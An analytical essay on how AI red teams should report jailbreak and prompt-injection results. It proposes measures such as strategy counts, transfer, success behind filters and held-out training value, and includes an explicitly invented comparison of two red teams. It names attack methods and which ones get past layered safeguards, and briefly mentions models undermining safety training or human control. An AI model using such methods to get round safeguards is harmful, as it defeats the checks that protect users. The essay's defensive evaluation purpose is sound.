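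A developer who sees only the 69% for PAIR on Mistral 7B might train the model against the variant that produced it, the appeal to authority after three rounds. If the training blocked that variant completely but had no effect on the others, the headline figure would fall to zero, but logical argument would still break 55 of the 100 requests and role-play would break 53. Maple and colleagues stress the 19 requests that the best variant misses. Many more than those 19 would remain exposed, because the other variants also break many of the requests that the best variant breaks. In practice, some protection would probably carry over, but Maple and colleagues did not train any models to test this.

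On all three models, the best bijection learning variant left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request was not in code. A developer who trained a model only on that variant would never show it a coded request. On Llama 3.1 8B, the variants with unchanged letters succeeded on 31 requests and the full set succeeded on 43, so 12 requests succeeded only in code.

VSM depends on which variants the researchers include, and adding useless ones raises it. The six bijection learning variants that leave letters unchanged have a mean ASR of about 66% on Mistral 7B, so counting only those gives a VSM of 0.19 instead of 0.80. UC grows with the number of attempts, and running 36 variants means making 36 attempts. To separate variety from repetition, a red team could run the best variant 36 times and compare its coverage with that of the full set. Maple and colleagues don't report this comparison. But their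 proposal takes little extra work, because researchers who choose a best variant have already run the others.

### Measures a defender can act on

Distributional reporting gives a better picture of an attack, but it still describes the undefended model. Six further measures would help a developer decide what to do with a red team's findings:

| Measure | Definition | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct strategies | Number of strategies with a confirmed success, and each one's share of all successes | Sorting attacks by strategy |
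| Coverage of unseen attacks | Share of attacks from another source whose strategies the red team had already found | An independent collection of attacks, and more sorting |
| Transfer | Share of successful attacks that also work, unchanged, on other models | Queries to other models |
| Success behind safeguards | ASR against the complete product, including its filters | Access to the product and time to adapt the attacks |
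| Held-out improvement | Fall in ASR on families of attack absent from the training data | At least one training run for each set of attacks |
| Lost usefulness | Rise in refusals of harmless requests and fall in completed tasks | Tests on harmless requests and on tasks with and without attacks |

Strategy counts are rare even in careful work. Wallace and colleagues measure GPT-Red's success rates but describe the variety of its attacks from inspection. A count alone can also mislead when a few strategies dominate. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that in one collection of prompt injections, two of the seven strategies supply about 80% of the examples. Ecologists have the same problem with species counts and often use an effective number, 1/Σs², where s is each species' share. If two strategies supply 40% of the attacks each and the other five supply 4% each, the effective number of strategies is about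 3.

To measure coverage of unseen attacks, a red team could use the Explainability Score, which He and colleagues adapted from earlier work on jailbreaks, or more simply judge whether each outside attack is covered. The result depends on which outside attacks the team chooses, so reports should name the collection used.

Testing whether an attack transfers to other models helps separate a weakness that many models share from a quirk of one. Chu and colleagues found that AIM, a fixed jailbreak prompt from the internet, worked for 99% of requests on Vicuna and none on Llama 3. Replaying attacks on other models is cheap compared with finding them. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven expert red-teamers submitted 2,894 prompt-injection strategies in 144 hours, at a cost of about $20,000. Of these, 386 worked on at least one model, or about $52 per successful strategy. A developer concerned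 with a single model may reasonably give transfer less weight.

Safeguards can reverse a ranking. Chu and colleagues ran their jailbreaks with eight added defenses, including filters that screen prompts. The table gives average ASRs over nine models for three of the jailbreaks:

| Jailbreak | No added defenses | All eight defenses |
|---|---|---|
| LAA | 87% | 0% |
| TAP | 65% | 19% |
| DrAttack | 63% | 36% |

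LAA starts from a ready-made jailbreak prompt, so its attacks are similar and easy for a filter to recognize. TAP writes new prompts, and DrAttack replaces suspicious words with harmless-looking ones. A company that runs these filters would learn more about its remaining weaknesses from DrAttack. However, an attacker who redesigned LAA to evade the filters might raise its success rate above 0%.

A red team has to attack the complete product to measure this. Testing each safeguard separately and multiplying the results assumes that they fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two safeguards that let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks:

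share that passes both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two defenses' failures. If each defense lets through 20% of attacks, 4% get past both when ρ is 0, but 12% do when ρ is 0.5. The formula assumes a fixed set of attacks, whereas a real attacker can look for one that passes both.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards together. From separate measurements of each safeguard, they estimated that the combination would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. The results also depended on the kind of attack. One of the safeguards, a classifier, cut the success rate of one kind from 74% to 3%. Another kind, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, still succeeded 19% of the time against that classifier, with a thirtieth as much search effort as the first.

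Improvement on held-out attacks is the closest measure of training value, and it can be negative. *AutoPI* cites a prompt injection experiment in which researchers added machine-generated attacks to a defender's training data. Most of the new attacks followed two templates. After training, the attack success rate of a family that the defender had not trained on rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Testing on new attacks from the same two templates could easily have missed this increase.

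Measuring how much usefulness a defense removes also takes more than one test. He et al. tried a filter called PromptGuard on an agent running on Qwen3-4B. Against ChatInject, it cut the attack success rate from 46.2% to 0.2%. It did no harm on ordinary tasks, where the agent finished 63.9% with the filter and 61.9% without it. But during the attack, the agent finished the user's task only 16.2% of the time with the filter, compared with 31.9% without it. The researchers explain that such filters discard the whole document when they detect an injection, including the parts the user needs.

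### An invented report on two red teams

Suppose a company hires two red teams, Alder and Birch, to attack the same assistant. Each team gets 100 harmful goals and 20 attempts per goal. The company then trains one copy of the model on 250 of Alder's successful attacks and another on 250 of Birch's, adding the same harmless examples to both sets. It tests both copies on 200 attacks from families that neither team used. Before training, 80 of those attacks succeeded (40%), and the model refused 0.5% of ordinary requests.

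| Measure | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts (of 2,000) | 1,200 (60%) | 300 (15%) |
| Goals broken (of 100) | 78 | 52 |
| Strategies with a confirmed success | 3 | 11 |
| Outside attacks covered (of 50) | 10 | 31 |
| Attacks that also work on a second model (of 100) | 12 | 41 |
| Goals broken behind the company's filters (of 100) | 4 | 23 |
| Held-out attacks that succeed after training (of 200) | 68 (34%) | 36 (18%) |
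| Ordinary requests refused after training | 0.6% | 0.9% |

A report with only the first two rows would rank Alder well ahead. Birch leads in the next five rows, and its attacks produced the stronger defense even though both training sets were the same size. The difference of 16 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 8 to 24, so it is probably not due to chance in the test attacks. The company should still train several copies on each set, because the random seed could also affect the result.

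The last row favors Alder, and its importance depends on how often people attack the assistant. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a million requests include 1,000 attacks. If those resemble the held-out attacks, the copy trained on Birch's data stops about 160 more of them but refuses about 3,000 more ordinary requests, or roughly 19 extra refusals for each extra attack stopped. The company might accept this if the attacks could lead to serious harm, but not if they mostly produce rude jokes.

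Alder's work is still useful because its 78 broken goals are the better warning about what an attacker could do without the filters. If Birch broke 13 goals that Alder never did, the teams together broke 91, so the company also learns from combining their results.

The numbers are invented to show that the order could swap, but real measurements could just as well confirm the original order. PIPETTE-Red, for example, had both the highest training ASR and the most useful attacks of the three red-teamers He and colleagues compared.

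### Objections to changing what red teams report

**Risk estimates still need the worst case.** An attacker who wants dangerous information needs only one method that works, so a company deciding whether to release a model has to know how often the best attack succeeds. Maple and colleagues accept this and propose reporting other measures alongside the best ASR. Finding the worst case also requires trying several attacks. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, He and colleagues broke 50% of task pairs with TAP and 92.5% with GENETIC, another attack that revises its own text. A red team using only TAP would have badly underestimated the risk. Red teams should therefore keep reporting worst-case ASR, along with the number of attempts behind it.

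**Measuring training value might take fewer training runs than Zhou and colleagues used.** They used 150 to 200 to predict the value of sets of attacks, which few outside teams could afford. With only 50 runs, the predictions were almost as good (a rank correlation of 0.893 instead of 0.917). Comparing two red teams, as in the invented report, takes two training runs, or ten if the company repeats each five times.

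For ordinary data, there are also estimates that need little or no retraining, and *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) lists several. One of them, LAVA, measures how far the training data is from the test data. Applied to attacks, such a method might give higher scores to those that resemble the test. It would then have missed the value of role-play if role-play helps against attacks that look nothing like it. Someone would have to check these estimates against real training runs before red teams relied on them.

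**The value of a set of attacks depends on a private training process.** Attacks that help one company may do little for another with different data or methods. A company can publish scores like those of Zhou and colleagues without revealing its methods, but outsiders can't reproduce the scores to check them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't solve this lack of transparency. A partial solution would be a public reference defense with an open model and a fixed training method and set of tests. Red teams could then compare their attacks against the same defense, though the ranking might differ on a company's own model.

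**Red teams will game any new score.** When Wen and colleagues rewarded RL-Hammer for variety, it produced the same strategy in different words. A human team paid per strategy could similarly split one strategy into ten with different names. An independent group could make this harder by sorting all the attacks under fixed rules and keeping the held-out attacks secret. If the score also penalizes over-refusal, improvement on held-out attacks is harder to inflate because the red team's attacks have to produce a better model.

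**Detailed reports can help attackers** by showing them which strategies pass a company's filters. Chu and colleagues acknowledged that comparing jailbreaks inevitably reveals which work best, and planned to share their findings with the companies whose models they tested. A red team could give the developer the full attacks but publish only totals, such as the number of strategies and the held-out improvement, and name the strategies once the developer has fixed the problem. Withholding details makes the results harder to check, though. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often can't correct a faulty comparison afterwards without very detailed records, so a trusted outsider should be able to see those records even if the public can't.

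### Who could measure what

The developer can measure everything in the invented report. Other groups depend on the access they have:

| Measure | Outside team that can only query models | Assessor inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, strategies, coverage, transfer | Yes | Yes |
| Success behind safeguards | For the whole product | For the whole product, and for each safeguard if the company allows it |
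| Held-out improvement | Only on an open model | If the company shares or runs the training comparison |
| Lost usefulness | For the current product | Before and after training, with access to both versions |

Filling in the last column became more realistic in autumn 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outside evaluators had often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. With only that version, they can't compare a model before and after it trains on a set of attacks. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading AI companies committed in September to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment.

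In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organizations that would work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining models during training, testing and internal use. The team will look for signs that models try to undermine their own safety training or human control.

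According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have six weeks from early December to use a handful of models, read the models' unedited reasoning, and review selected tests and many records from earlier training and evaluation runs. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the program doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

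Neither Apollo Research nor Transluce has announced plans to measure the training value of attacks, and the access Transluce lists doesn't include the ability to train models. But Transluce can request more access, and it will report publicly which requests OpenAI approved or declined. An assessor with that right could ask whether the company has compared training sets from different red teams, and request the results. If it hasn't, the assessor could propose a comparison and choose the held-out attacks, so that the people who built the defense don't also choose its test.

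A team with no access to training can still report, for each goal, how many attempts it made, how many succeeded, how it judged them, and which variants worked. It can also sort its successes by strategy, replay them on other models, and fine-tune a small open model on them as a rough test of their value as training data.

A red team can also give the developer its failed attempts, which most red teams have little reason to keep. Without them, the developer can't repeat Kaushik and colleagues' comparison of successful attempts with a random sample.
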